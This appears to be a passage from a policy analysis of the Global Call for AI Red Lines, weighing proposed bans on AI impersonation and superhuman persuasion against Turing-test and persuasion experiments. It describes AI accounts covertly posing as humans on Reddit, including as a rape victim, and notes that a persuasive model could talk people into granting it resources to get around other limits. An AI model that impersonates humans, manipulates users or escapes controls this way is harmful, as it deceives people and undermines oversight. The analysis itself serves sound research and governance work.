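Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mentioned nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that humans cannot switch off, but not impersonation. Other outlets probably featured impersonation because it is easy to picture, so their coverage is poor evidence that governments were keen on a red line against it. Bengio presented the campaign to the UN Security Council later that week, and Segerie reported that almost all the members favoured some kind of red line. The statements he quoted were about autonomous weapons, access to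 prohibited weapons and human control, not impersonation or manipulation.

### A call without lines

The main complaint in Gizmodo's article was that the campaign had left the hard part, deciding what to prohibit, to governments. The campaign had set a deadline and called for a treaty with clear prohibitions, a way to verify them and an independent body to oversee them. But governments have competing interests in what the treaty prohibits. Gizmodo noted, for example, that American intelligence officials were already annoyed with AI companies for refusing to let their tools be used for domestic surveillance.

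Habryka, who was glad overall that the campaign existed, made a sharper version of the complaint in a thread on *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie's page on LessWrong. He wrote that a red line ought to be bright and clear, yet the call "does not actually suggest any specific concrete red line". The examples did not help him much because they looked like the usual targets of AI regulation, and he could not tell how the campaign differed from any other request for rules.

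Habryka also gave an example of the problems a loosely worded red line can cause. The UN Secretary-General had told the Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka thought that current systems already give a little help with biological weapons, so this line had been crossed before it was proposed. Taken seriously, it would require an immediate halt to AI development, which the Secretary-General presumably did not want.

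Segerie replied that this particular line was not the campaign's, and agreed that some red lines are useless or worse. But he said that putting a specific one into the letter would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure how to word the different lines, and he thought some wordings would have done more harm than good. He said the right wording would have to come from a dedicated negotiation. He described the letter as the first step and finding the best red lines as the second, and said the second had already begun and he had run a workshop on it that day. He conceded that keeping the call broad could seem "vague or even evasive".

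He was less troubled than Habryka by the lack of natural stopping points. He argued that regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft set a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000. They could have chosen a limit ten times higher or lower, but he thought having a limit mattered much more than its exact value. A technical body could work out the details for AI and update them as the science changed, so the treaty would not need to include them.

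Segerie is right about the wording. In the impersonation example, one word determines whether a victim of telephone fraud has any protection, and a letter to 200 busy people is a bad place to choose that word. A reader of the launch post added, in support of Segerie, that diplomats may be more willing to negotiate if the campaign leaves them some decisions to make.

Habryka's argument about arbitrary limits, however, applies less well to impersonation than to weapons or persuasion. Help with a pathogen and persuasiveness are matters of degree, but a chatbot either says it is an AI when asked or it doesn't. This made impersonation one of the easiest examples on the website to turn into the bright line he was looking for.

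The reply also leaves unanswered the complaint that the call commits nobody to anything specific. The letter could have named subjects, such as posing as human or manipulating children, and left the wording to diplomats. Without them, a government could agree to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions, as the United States and China had already done, and claim to have answered the call. The website describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, so impersonation would be dropped as soon as one important government objected, and no signatory could complain of a broken promise. Segerie might respond that naming subjects would have lost signatures, as naming extinction would have done, and he may be right. He also thought that 300 reports of Nobel laureates asking for global rules were worth having even if no treaty followed.

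When Habryka pressed him for precise lines, Segerie offered two that he considered ready for use, the critical levels for AI self-improvement and cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. He had no equivalent for manipulation, now that OpenAI had dropped its critical level for persuasion. A later post from the campaign's side, *AI red lines a research agenda*, still lists identifying good red lines and drafting them in legal language as work to be done.

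## Superhuman persuasion joins the proposals, December 2025 to mid-2026

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaign's lead organisers, had argued that a dedicated negotiation would have to find the right wording for each red line. No government opened one that autumn, so the organisers held expert workshops instead. In December 2025, experts in London discussed preventing the release of AI systems with "superhuman persuasion". By July 2026, the campaign had added its own example to its website. That example is much narrower, because it applies only when somebody uses such a system to manipulate a large population.

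### A closed session in London

The London meeting was part of the seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. The Future Society, one of the groups behind the campaign, organised the roundtable with the OECD and UNESCO. According to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), about 140 people attended on 4 December. Seventy-six of them, from 16 countries, joined a closed session to discuss which AI risks nobody should ever permit. They came from governments, national AI safety institutes, AI companies, universities and civil society.

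The Future Society published the results in February 2026. The participants had spoken under the Chatham House rule, so readers cannot tell whether a given idea came from a regulator or from someone at an AI company. The organisers said the red lines "do not represent full consensus" and described them as ideas that gathered notable support, but they gave no vote counts. By contrast, they reported "strong consensus" that independent bodies should test models before release.

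The published results cover seven domains, and the first is large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety. The order may not mean much, because a summary table at the end starts with weapons of mass destruction. Including manipulation was still a real change, because the campaign's launch list had nothing on it apart from AI posing as human. The description of the danger closely follows the definition of harmful manipulation in the EU's code of practice.

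Besides propaganda, participants worried about chatbots that feed delusions or encourage suicide, and products that hold children's attention to collect their data. Some were also concerned about systems with enough information about their users to predict how they will react, and that steer them by leaving things out, which may involve no false statements.

They discussed three red lines in this domain, each in a different form. The one on self-harm prohibits a behaviour: AI must never encourage people to hurt themselves or others. For child sexual abuse material, they wanted a capability limit that would make publicly available systems unable to generate it. The third concerns highly persuasive systems and mixes several ideas. No red line in any of the seven domains would stop AI from posing as human.

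### How persuasive is too persuasive?

The London proposal would prohibit deploying systems whose "superhuman persuasion" abilities depend on behavioural targeting or psychological profiling. It does not define "superhuman", but its test would bar developers from publicly releasing a system shown to be capable of changing users' beliefs, or making them form attachments such as romantic feelings, on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users.

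The test covers some systems that are not superhuman in any ordinary sense. A companion app might argue poorly about politics and still lead half its users to fall in love with it. A regulator would learn very little about that danger by comparing the app with expert human persuaders, so including attachments makes the test better than a simple contest between AI and human debaters.

"A large proportion of users" is a worse choice because it favours popular products. A chatbot with a billion users might still pass if it made 2 percent of them, or 20 million people, emotionally dependent. An app with a thousand users would fail if it did the same to 600. A limit on the total number of people affected would address the first case, though somebody would still have to choose the number.

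Another difficulty is that a developer would have to detect attachments before release, although they can take months to form. The participants recognised that these harms are cumulative and that a model's behaviour may change once people are using it, so they wanted compulsory monitoring of systems with many users. But if the harm is found only after release, the regulator has to withdraw a product that people are already attached to. It is also unclear whether the test, which mentions only public release, would apply to a system that a political party bought privately and used on voters.

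### Whose side the system is on

Participants identified "secret loyalty" as a key feature of unacceptable persuasion. A system has a secret loyalty if its provider or deployer has covertly designed it to serve their interests rather than the user's. For example, a shopping assistant might claim to search the whole market while favouring its maker's products. An app that openly aims to help people stop smoking could change the beliefs of nearly everyone who uses it without betraying any of them. A test that measures only changes in belief would give the two similar scores, or might even rate the stop-smoking app as more dangerous.

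Secret loyalty should also be easier to prove than most kinds of manipulation. An investigator could demand the company's design documents and its instructions to the model, without reconstructing what happened in a user's mind. But the definition requires that somebody designed the loyalty. If a companion chatbot learned in training to make people dependent, its developer could truthfully deny planning this.

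The proposal leaves open whether a system must be both disloyal and highly persuasive to cross the red line. If it must be both, the red line would not cover a highly persuasive system that openly works for a political party, or a mediocre assistant that secretly works for an advertiser. If secret loyalty is enough, the red line might cover any chatbot that makes undisclosed sponsored recommendations. That may well deserve a ban, but it is a much more ordinary commercial practice than superhuman persuasion, and governments would probably treat it as a consumer law issue.

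Secret loyalty differs from deception of overseers because the company may know about it while users do not. Participants discussing loss of control also pointed out that a model without access to computers or money might persuade people to get these for it. A highly persuasive system could therefore get around other red lines even if it never manipulated the public. This is a strong reason to measure persuasive ability before release, whatever a developer plans to do with the system.

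### Uplift studies and the case against waiting for them

Participants suggested using "uplift studies" to find out whether a model has crossed the line. These studies compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working by itself. For persuasion, researchers could ask some campaign volunteers to talk to undecided voters unaided, give others suggestions from a chatbot, and let the chatbot talk to a third group of voters on its own. The uplift would be how much more often voters changed their minds in the groups with AI.

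The result would depend heavily on which humans the chatbot is compared with. A chatbot that easily beats volunteers may do no better than professional canvassers, and only a comparison with professionals could show that it is superhuman. Such a study would also measure all kinds of persuasion, so the researchers would have to examine the conversations separately for manipulation. The participants did not settle how much uplift would be acceptable.

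Some participants were wary of relying on this kind of evidence. They noted that people dispute what counts as "material" manipulation, and that it is hard to prove an AI system caused a particular person's psychological harm because effects vary between people and often appear late. Several argued that if governments wait for the "quantifiable evidence" that the industry demands, they may never act. That is a fair warning about harm to individuals, but a weaker objection to uplift studies. A study can show that a model is unusually persuasive without showing what it did to any one teenager, and the general finding is enough for a rule about release.

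Participants also disagreed about children. Some wanted strict bans, while others feared that broad restrictions would infringe children's freedom of expression and association or leave them unprepared for a world full of AI. An AI tutor that adapts to a pupil needs to know a lot about them, and that knowledge also makes manipulation easier. Participants expected companies to lobby against such red lines and perhaps withdraw their services from strict countries. Those threats may affect whether a government adopts a rule, but they aren't evidence that the rule is wrong.

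In the human rights domain, participants regarded the central collection of personal data as a major cause of large-scale manipulation, and wanted regulators to stop accepting a company's stated intentions as a justification for collecting it. Limits on data would avoid the problem of measuring persuasion, but they would not be enough by themselves, because people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves in conversation.

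### The website's two conditions

By July 2026, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website included examples on children's safety and on "large-scale superhuman persuasion". The children's example clearly draws heavily on the London session. It includes the session's proposals for a child-rights impact assessment before release and continuous monitoring afterwards, and gives the same reason, that harms build up and may not be visible at first.

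The persuasion example departs further from what the London participants discussed. The campaign left out romantic attachments, mental health and secret loyalty. The example would ban deploying AI systems whose persuasive abilities "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and that "are used to manipulate large populations simultaneously", such as through personalised disinformation campaigns and coordinated influence operations that target elections and social stability.

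Because the two conditions are joined by "and", a system has to meet both of them.

| Persuasive ability | Somebody uses it to manipulate a large population | Nobody uses it in that way |
|---|---|---|
| Above human experts | Prohibited: a government uses the system to deceive millions of voters in a neighbouring country | Allowed: a company releases the same system as a general-purpose assistant |
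| At or below the level of human experts | Allowed: a party's chatbot lies to a million voters as skilfully as a professional campaigner would | Allowed: a shop's chatbot answers questions about deliveries |

The party's chatbot is the most troubling case. As OpenAI had recognised in 2023, software that only matches a human persuader can do enormous damage because it costs so little to run. Under the campaign's wording, the party could defend itself by showing that its chatbot lies no better than its own staff, a defence that would be odd in a law against fraud.

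The case for allowing the general-purpose assistant is stronger. A system better at persuasion than any human expert might persuade patients to keep taking their medicine or drinkers to seek help, and a ban on the ability would lose those benefits. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the red line doesn't apply until somebody uses a copy for a manipulation campaign. The London proposal was meant to prevent such a release.

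The same exemption covers someone who uses a superhuman system to manipulate a central banker or a dozen generals, because they are not a large population. The EU's code of practice and the London discussion both treat high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets. The word "simultaneously" creates another loophole, since an operator might manipulate a city's residents one district at a time.

Even when a government deceives its neighbour's voters, it could be hard to prove that it crossed this red line. A regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and that the system "demonstrably" exceeds human experts, without any guidance on which experts to use or how to compare the system with them. The operator of a secret campaign is unlikely to hand over its system for testing. This red line is not very clear, although the World Economic Forum article of March 2025 put clarity first among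 the properties that make a red line effective and enforceable.

The campaign may have wanted both conditions so that the red line would apply only to the worst cases, on which governments are most likely to agree. That aim is reasonable, but the ability condition is a poor way to protect honest persuasion, because the word "manipulate" already excludes it. Without the ability condition, the example would simply ban using AI for mass manipulation, and without the condition on use, it would be close to the capability threshold discussed in London. Either version would cover more than the present one. Experiments can show whether current systems already exceed human experts, but the red line would not cover the party's chatbot whatever the results.

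Children get much stronger protection. The campaign's example would prohibit using AI for manipulative interactions with minors, regardless of how persuasive the system is or how many people it reaches. A chatbot of modest ability that manipulates one 17-year-old girl would breach this example, but once she turned 18 it could continue without breaching either of the new examples. Children do need more protection than adults, but the new examples give an individual adult almost none.

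### Mass manipulation under two headings

The campaign still divides its examples into uses and behaviours, and it put superhuman persuasion under uses. However, it still describes behaviours as what AI systems "can do", and by that description persuasive ability above the expert level belongs under behaviours.

The campaign also revised its cyberattack example, listed under behaviours, to include "AI-assisted mass social engineering attacks accessible to novice actors" that aim to extract login details. Social engineering is a form of manipulation, so each heading now covers one kind of mass manipulation. The cyberattack example applies if AI puts large-scale attacks within a beginner's reach, while the election example applies only if AI is better than the experts.

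The cyber example prohibits "uncontrolled release", so a developer could breach it before anyone's password was stolen. The campaign has therefore already written something like a capability threshold for one form of mass manipulation, and could have written a similar one for political manipulation.

The headings also don't reliably show who must comply. The weapons example is under behaviours, yet it prohibits deploying certain systems, which is something people and companies do. The self-replication example, also under behaviours, prohibits both development and deployment. The impersonation example is under uses, but its wording also prohibits deployment. A diplomat who inferred from the headings that customers are responsible for uses and developers for behaviours would often be wrong.

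The arrangement also makes a useful precedent easy to miss. The campaign cites Google DeepMind's safety framework as one example of how AI companies have begun to put red lines on behaviours into practice. That framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but the campaign doesn't mention it in connection with persuasion, so readers would have to look elsewhere for evidence that a company can measure this ability.

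These are only examples. But the campaign revised its list after months of discussion about how to turn general worries into enforceable rules, and the persuasion example is harder to enforce than the campaign's original example on impersonation.

### Did six workshops reach the same answer?

The campaign claims wide agreement that mass manipulation belongs on the list. According to its website, it held six workshops in five countries in six months, and the same six risk domains "surfaced independently" at every one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This list would be impressive evidence of what an international agreement could include if six unconnected groups of experts had produced it.

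The groups were connected. The Future Society ran the London session, and Segerie (2026) states in his CV that he convened the one in Delhi in February 2026, whose title included the words "Toward Global Convergence on AI Red Lines". AI Safety Connect, which co-hosted the wider event in Delhi, announced that the workshop would build on the Global Call and identify "areas of convergence across jurisdictions". The campaign's two lead organisers, Segerie and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, were among the speakers. According to *The Athens Roundtable*, one organisation's account of the London meeting, some participants had also signed the Call.

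Several of the workshops also had purposes other than choosing risks. *AI red lines a research agenda* describes an October 2025 workshop in New York, probably the first on the campaign's list, as an effort to harmonise AI companies' thresholds. Segerie describes the result of a workshop at UNESCO in Paris as consensus on political bottlenecks. The last event on the list, a conference at the Paris university Sciences Po, seems to be the one in Les Mardis de l'IA's *From Principles to Practice*. Its programme consisted of speeches, a panel on putting AI principles into practice and a conversation about ethics. Manipulation may well have come up at all three, but a topic raised in a panel discussion has much less support than one that participants choose for a list of prohibitions.

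The Future Society's published results from London list seven domains. They combine manipulation and children's safety, which the campaign lists separately, and include two domains missing from the campaign's six: control of critical infrastructure and human rights. All six of the campaign's risks did come up in London, so the claim is not false, but somebody decided afterwards which domains to separate and which to leave out. The same six risks appear in *International AI Governance*, The Future Society's description of its own work. The organisation may have taken them from the workshops or brought them there.

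People who accept an invitation to discuss red lines, and read the host's examples beforehand, will tend to start from the same list. This doesn't show that the organisers told anyone what to think, and government officials and employees of AI companies are unlikely to name a risk merely because their host is worried about it. But the six workshops are better evidence that people already interested in red lines would accept them for these risks than that the wider world has converged on these risks.

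A red line on manipulation in particular has some support outside the campaign. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, sees broad agreement on the need for red lines against AI systems "built to manipulate or exploit". Its other examples are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. None of these is among the campaign's six domains, so the organisation does not seem to have copied the campaign's list. Its wording also concerns a system's purpose, which is closer to the London participants' idea of secret loyalty than to superhuman ability.

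The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Extreme risks from AI*, a webinar announcement, lists large-scale manipulation that could undermine democracy among independent experts' four main concerns. This is weaker support because the announcement also promotes the Global Call, and one of the speakers, Nicolas Miailhe, founded The Future Society. Together the two sources make it plausible that many people want some red line on manipulation, but they provide no support for the campaign's particular combination of superhuman ability and mass use.

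Impersonation remains on the campaign's list of examples but is not among the six domains. The experts did not necessarily reject it, since the six also omit nuclear command and mass surveillance. Participants may have considered it a kind of manipulation, or a problem that disclosure laws already address. But the workshops, the campaign's main new evidence of agreement, do not obviously support its claim of broad consensus on impersonation.

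Further wording may come from a UNESCO network of civil society groups and universities, which has a subgroup on international red lines. The network began in June 2025, and Iliadis belongs to its coordinating group, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins UNESCO’s Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics*. The campaign reports that the subgroup has spent months refining possible red lines by discussing them and reviewing earlier proposals. The campaign's website does not quote any of the subgroup's possible red lines, so it does not yet offer governments clearer wording from the subgroup on persuasion or impersonation.

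## Experiments on AI persuasion and on passing as human

Two of the examples on the campaign's website, impersonation and superhuman persuasion, depend on facts that researchers can test. In written conversation, current models can pass as human and persuade people better than human experts can. In experiments published in 2026, interrogators choosing between an AI and a real person judged the AI to be the human more than half the time, and commercial models out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers. But the persuasion example also requires mass manipulation, and there is little evidence of that.

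### Passing as human

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026; results released in 2025), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with 126 students and 158 online workers. Interrogators who could not tell the difference would take the machine for the person about half the time. The interrogators in the study chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 percent of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 percent.

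Those figures are for models told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. When Jones and Bergen told the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them facts about the game and recent news, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games and Llama 38 percent. The researchers had also chosen the character after trying five prompts and seven models, so 73 percent is closer to the best result they could get than to what a typical chatbot would achieve.

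If a model passes as human only when someone writes a character for it, a use prohibition aimed at that person would cover much of the danger. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do it. A later experiment in Finnish weakens this point. For *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers gave a model the same description of the game that human players received and asked it to write its own instructions for playing the human. They added only a length limit, to keep its answers about as long as the human's. The model passed, but with only 36 games, the margin of error on the final verdicts is about 16 percentage points either way.

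The results also depended on the models following instructions to pose as human. Jones and Bergen note that a model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. A short set of instructions was evidently enough to prevent this. In 19 percent of games, the interrogator asked whether a witness was human, and a system that had to answer honestly would have lost immediately. Under the behaviour prohibition in the OECD.AI article, these models should not have posed as human, whatever their instructions.

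Whether a system crosses this red line also depends on what share of users it must fool, which the campaign's example doesn't specify. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. It won 23 percent of its games, partly because some interrogators thought an AI would not be so rude. ELIZA would therefore cross the red line if fooling a fifth of users were enough. With the right prompt, GPT-4.5 and Llama would cross it even if the standard were that people do no better than chance at telling the system from a human.

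The interrogators also knew that one witness was a machine and were trying to catch it. Help desk customers usually aren't trying to catch a machine, so they are probably easier to fool. But the human witnesses might have won more often if somebody had told them to play an appealing character. The participants were students and online workers, so the experiment provides no evidence about small children or people with dementia, the groups that most worried Toby Walsh. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably helped participants identify the machine. The students did better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask about life on their own campus.

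In a replication with 205 people and longer, 15-minute games, interrogators still picked GPT-5, playing the same character, as the human 59 percent of the time. This is lower than GPT-4.5's 73 percent, but the researchers changed both the model and the time limit, so the cause of the drop is unclear. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating particular people, describes an earlier game in which people did a little better. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a human or a bot, and those who got a bot recognised it 60 percent of the time.

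Passing as human is harder for machines in speech than in text. In a test of spoken dialogue, *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly told people from machines about 73 percent of the time. A voice bot may therefore fail to fool a wary listener, but a frightened parent who gets a call from a "kidnapped" child does not listen as critically as a judge in an experiment.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

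In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The conversations moved their final ratings by an average of 9.4 points, compared with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

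The researchers then studied what made the models more persuasive and used software to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Professional fact-checkers reviewed a sample and mostly agreed with the software.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Rose with size among models that the researchers had tuned identically, but varied widely among commercial models |
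| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 | For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate, against 78 percent with other instructions |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | The share of accurate claims fell by 2 points |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 | The share of accurate claims fell by 13 points |

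Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but they also got more of those claims wrong. Falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one version of Llama to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. A rule against deliberate lying would therefore leave models with most of this persuasive power, which is fine if the worry is manipulation but not if it is superhuman persuasion of any kind.

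Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. The London proposal covers only persuasion that relies on targeting or profiling, so a developer could leave profiling out, fall outside the proposal, and lose very little persuasive effect. Profiling was one of the weakest methods of political persuasion in a single sitting, but it may matter more over months of conversation with a companion app, which the experiments did not test.

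The results also complicate capability thresholds. GPT-4o gained 3.5 points without getting larger, so a test before its first release would soon have been out of date. The researchers also had a second model choose among the drafts of a small open model, which anyone can download. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but a threshold that applied only to the largest models would not cover it.

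Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination they could assemble would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and the views of those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. For GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later. The study had no human persuaders, so it could not show whether any of these effects exceeded what human experts can achieve.

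### Against people paid to win

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another experiment, in which 1,242 people answered trivia questions while either an AI or a human with money at stake tried to sway them. The AI systems changed people's beliefs by 17 percentage points and the humans by 9. Few people have strong feelings about trivia, though, and the human persuaders were not experts.

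Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations with a human or an AI. Three experiments covered ten positions on British policy and measured attitudes before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

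| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | As a representative sample of the British public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 talented amateurs | As the best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | From a fundraising firm; typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
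| 56 elite debaters | As semi-finalists or better in a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | As those who returned for a second experiment | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

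The fourth experiment measured behaviour, using small amounts of real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

These results seem to meet the standard "demonstrably exceed human expert levels", at least in text. The AI models tested were commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The superhuman general-purpose assistant that the campaign's example would allow therefore already exists, and a strict ban on releasing anything above expert level would apply to products that companies already sell.

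### Expert at what, and for how long?

Even so, "above expert level" describes a contest under particular rules, and different rules can produce a different winner.

Speed mattered most. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it tied exactly with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Nobody who runs a persuasion campaign has a reason to slow the AI down, so an operator accused of crossing the red line would have a poor defence in arguing that its system is no better than a person, only faster. But the debaters could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, whereas a real campaign team would have prepared answers ready.

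The AI's lead varied from 3.0 to 9.6 points depending on the policy issue, and was larger with people who started out opposed and with those who knew less about the subject. All participants had chosen to take part in online surveys and were talking to strangers. The experiments did not include doctors writing to their own patients or friends texting friends, who might do much better than champion debaters.

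The choice of experts also affects the benchmark. On policy issues, the canvassers did slightly worse than the best amateurs, so a regulator who defined expertise by professional experience would set a lower benchmark than one who defined it by success in debating competitions. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than anyone they tested.

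The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans'. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

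Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The accuracy of a persuader's claims had almost no bearing on whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A use prohibition that relies on victims to complain would therefore miss a lot of manipulation, because victims would often feel well informed.

In a live chat, the long, instant replies that make an AI more persuasive also help to reveal that it is an AI. Participants in the persuasion experiments did not know whether their partner was an AI, but no person can write 294 words in a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down, people found it more human and less convincing. In Jones and Bergen's experiments on passing as human, the models could send only 300 characters at a time. This conflict between persuading and passing as human largely disappears on a forum, where people expect long posts but not instant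 replies.

### The Zurich accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview without telling anyone. The Decoder put the total at 1,783 comments. OpenAI also used material from this forum for its persuasion tests. Members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short anonymous summary by the researchers, describes their results. For each post they chose, AI models wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The reply usually went up after about 15 minutes. One version of the system received only the post. A second also received another model's guesses at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. The researchers had trained a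 third on comments that had won deltas.

The version with personal details won a delta 18 percent of the time and the version without them 17 percent, so profiling again added almost nothing. The version trained on old comments won one 9 percent of the time, and human comments did so about 3 percent of the time. The researchers also compared their system with "experts", frequent commenters who had already won at least 30 deltas, and the version with personal details ranked in the 98th percentile.

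These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the posters or somebody else had deleted the rest. If people who disliked the AI's comments were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rate is too high. The researchers also did not assign posts at random to humans and AI. The human average includes offhand remarks by people who made little effort, while the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. The comparison with experts is fairer, but it uses comments from the year before the experiment, on posts the experts had chosen themselves. A delta also records only what someone was willing to say publicly that day, so it doesn't show what they believed a month later.

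Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) also reported a complaint from the forum's moderators, who said the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. When an account won a delta, either its argument or its invented life story may have persuaded the poster, and the summary does not separate the two.

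The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. They had a serious scientific reason for secrecy, because people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently, and most persuasion studies rely on paid volunteers who do know. But they could have kept the experiment secret without inventing a rape victim. Without the invented biographies, the study would have been less offensive and its results easier to interpret. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

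The summary states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. However, a university spokesperson said that the committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study wrong "on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action, as Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported. The moderators feared that publication would encourage others to do the same, and the researchers decided not to publish.

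They also reported that no forum users had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is weaker evidence of passing as human than a Turing test, because nobody asked the users whether they suspected AI, and some may have suspected it without saying so. Still, the accounts lasted for months in a community whose members read arguments closely.

The campaign's impersonation example would almost certainly cover these accounts, even though they were part of a research project. The persuasion example probably would not, because the accounts approached about a thousand posters individually, on a forum of nearly four million members, and the claim that they beat experts is disputable. The rule against posing as human would therefore have protected these posters from manipulation better than the rule against manipulation.

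### From the laboratory to observed harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before the results on expert persuaders, concluded that AI systems in experiments are often at least as persuasive as non-experts. That now looks too cautious. The report also found little systematic evidence of widespread or especially effective manipulation in the real world, and this finding still deserves weight. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that people had widely shared the content. Only about 1 percent of the posts that social media users or platforms flagged as misleading were AI-generated.

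The *International AI Safety Report* gives several reasons for the difference. Distributing a message often costs more than writing it, so cheap writing helps propagandists less than one might expect. In real life, people have more to lose from changing their minds than they do in a survey, and they also hear opposing views. Hackenburg and colleagues add that few people will argue about politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes unless they are paid.

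Some of the missing evidence may be hard to find. The Reddit experiment became public because the researchers disclosed it, but a government running a similar experiment would not disclose it. AI also influences people outside the laboratory in ways unrelated to propaganda. The *International AI Safety Report* cites one estimate that consumers' complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation when AI had written them. It also describes companion-app users who developed strong emotional dependence or delusions, and some who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, although investigations into those cases continue.

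Contests against expert persuaders do not measure that kind of harm, or influence that people fail to notice. In another experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, 1,506 people wrote about social media with help from a biased AI that suggested text. Their beliefs shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30 percent detected the bias. A champion debater could not serve as a benchmark here, because the AI never openly argued with anyone.

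Studies have not found that labelling content as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, and people who know a lot about AI are as easy to deceive as other people.

Political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI for two-way conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. How much this matters will depend on how often and when the operators can reach people. An effect that shrinks from 13 points to 2 within a year would do little to change a country's views lastingly, but it could still influence an election if operators reached enough voters in the last week of the campaign.

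## What governments and the UN took up in 2026

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines had hoped to advance red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, then at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and bring them to the General Assembly by December. Governments discussed AI far more than before, and UN officials explicitly asked for red lines. But manipulation came up mainly as a risk to children and mental health, and AI posing as human barely came up. As of early December, governments had not reached the agreement that the organisers wanted by the end of the year.

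### New Delhi and Évian

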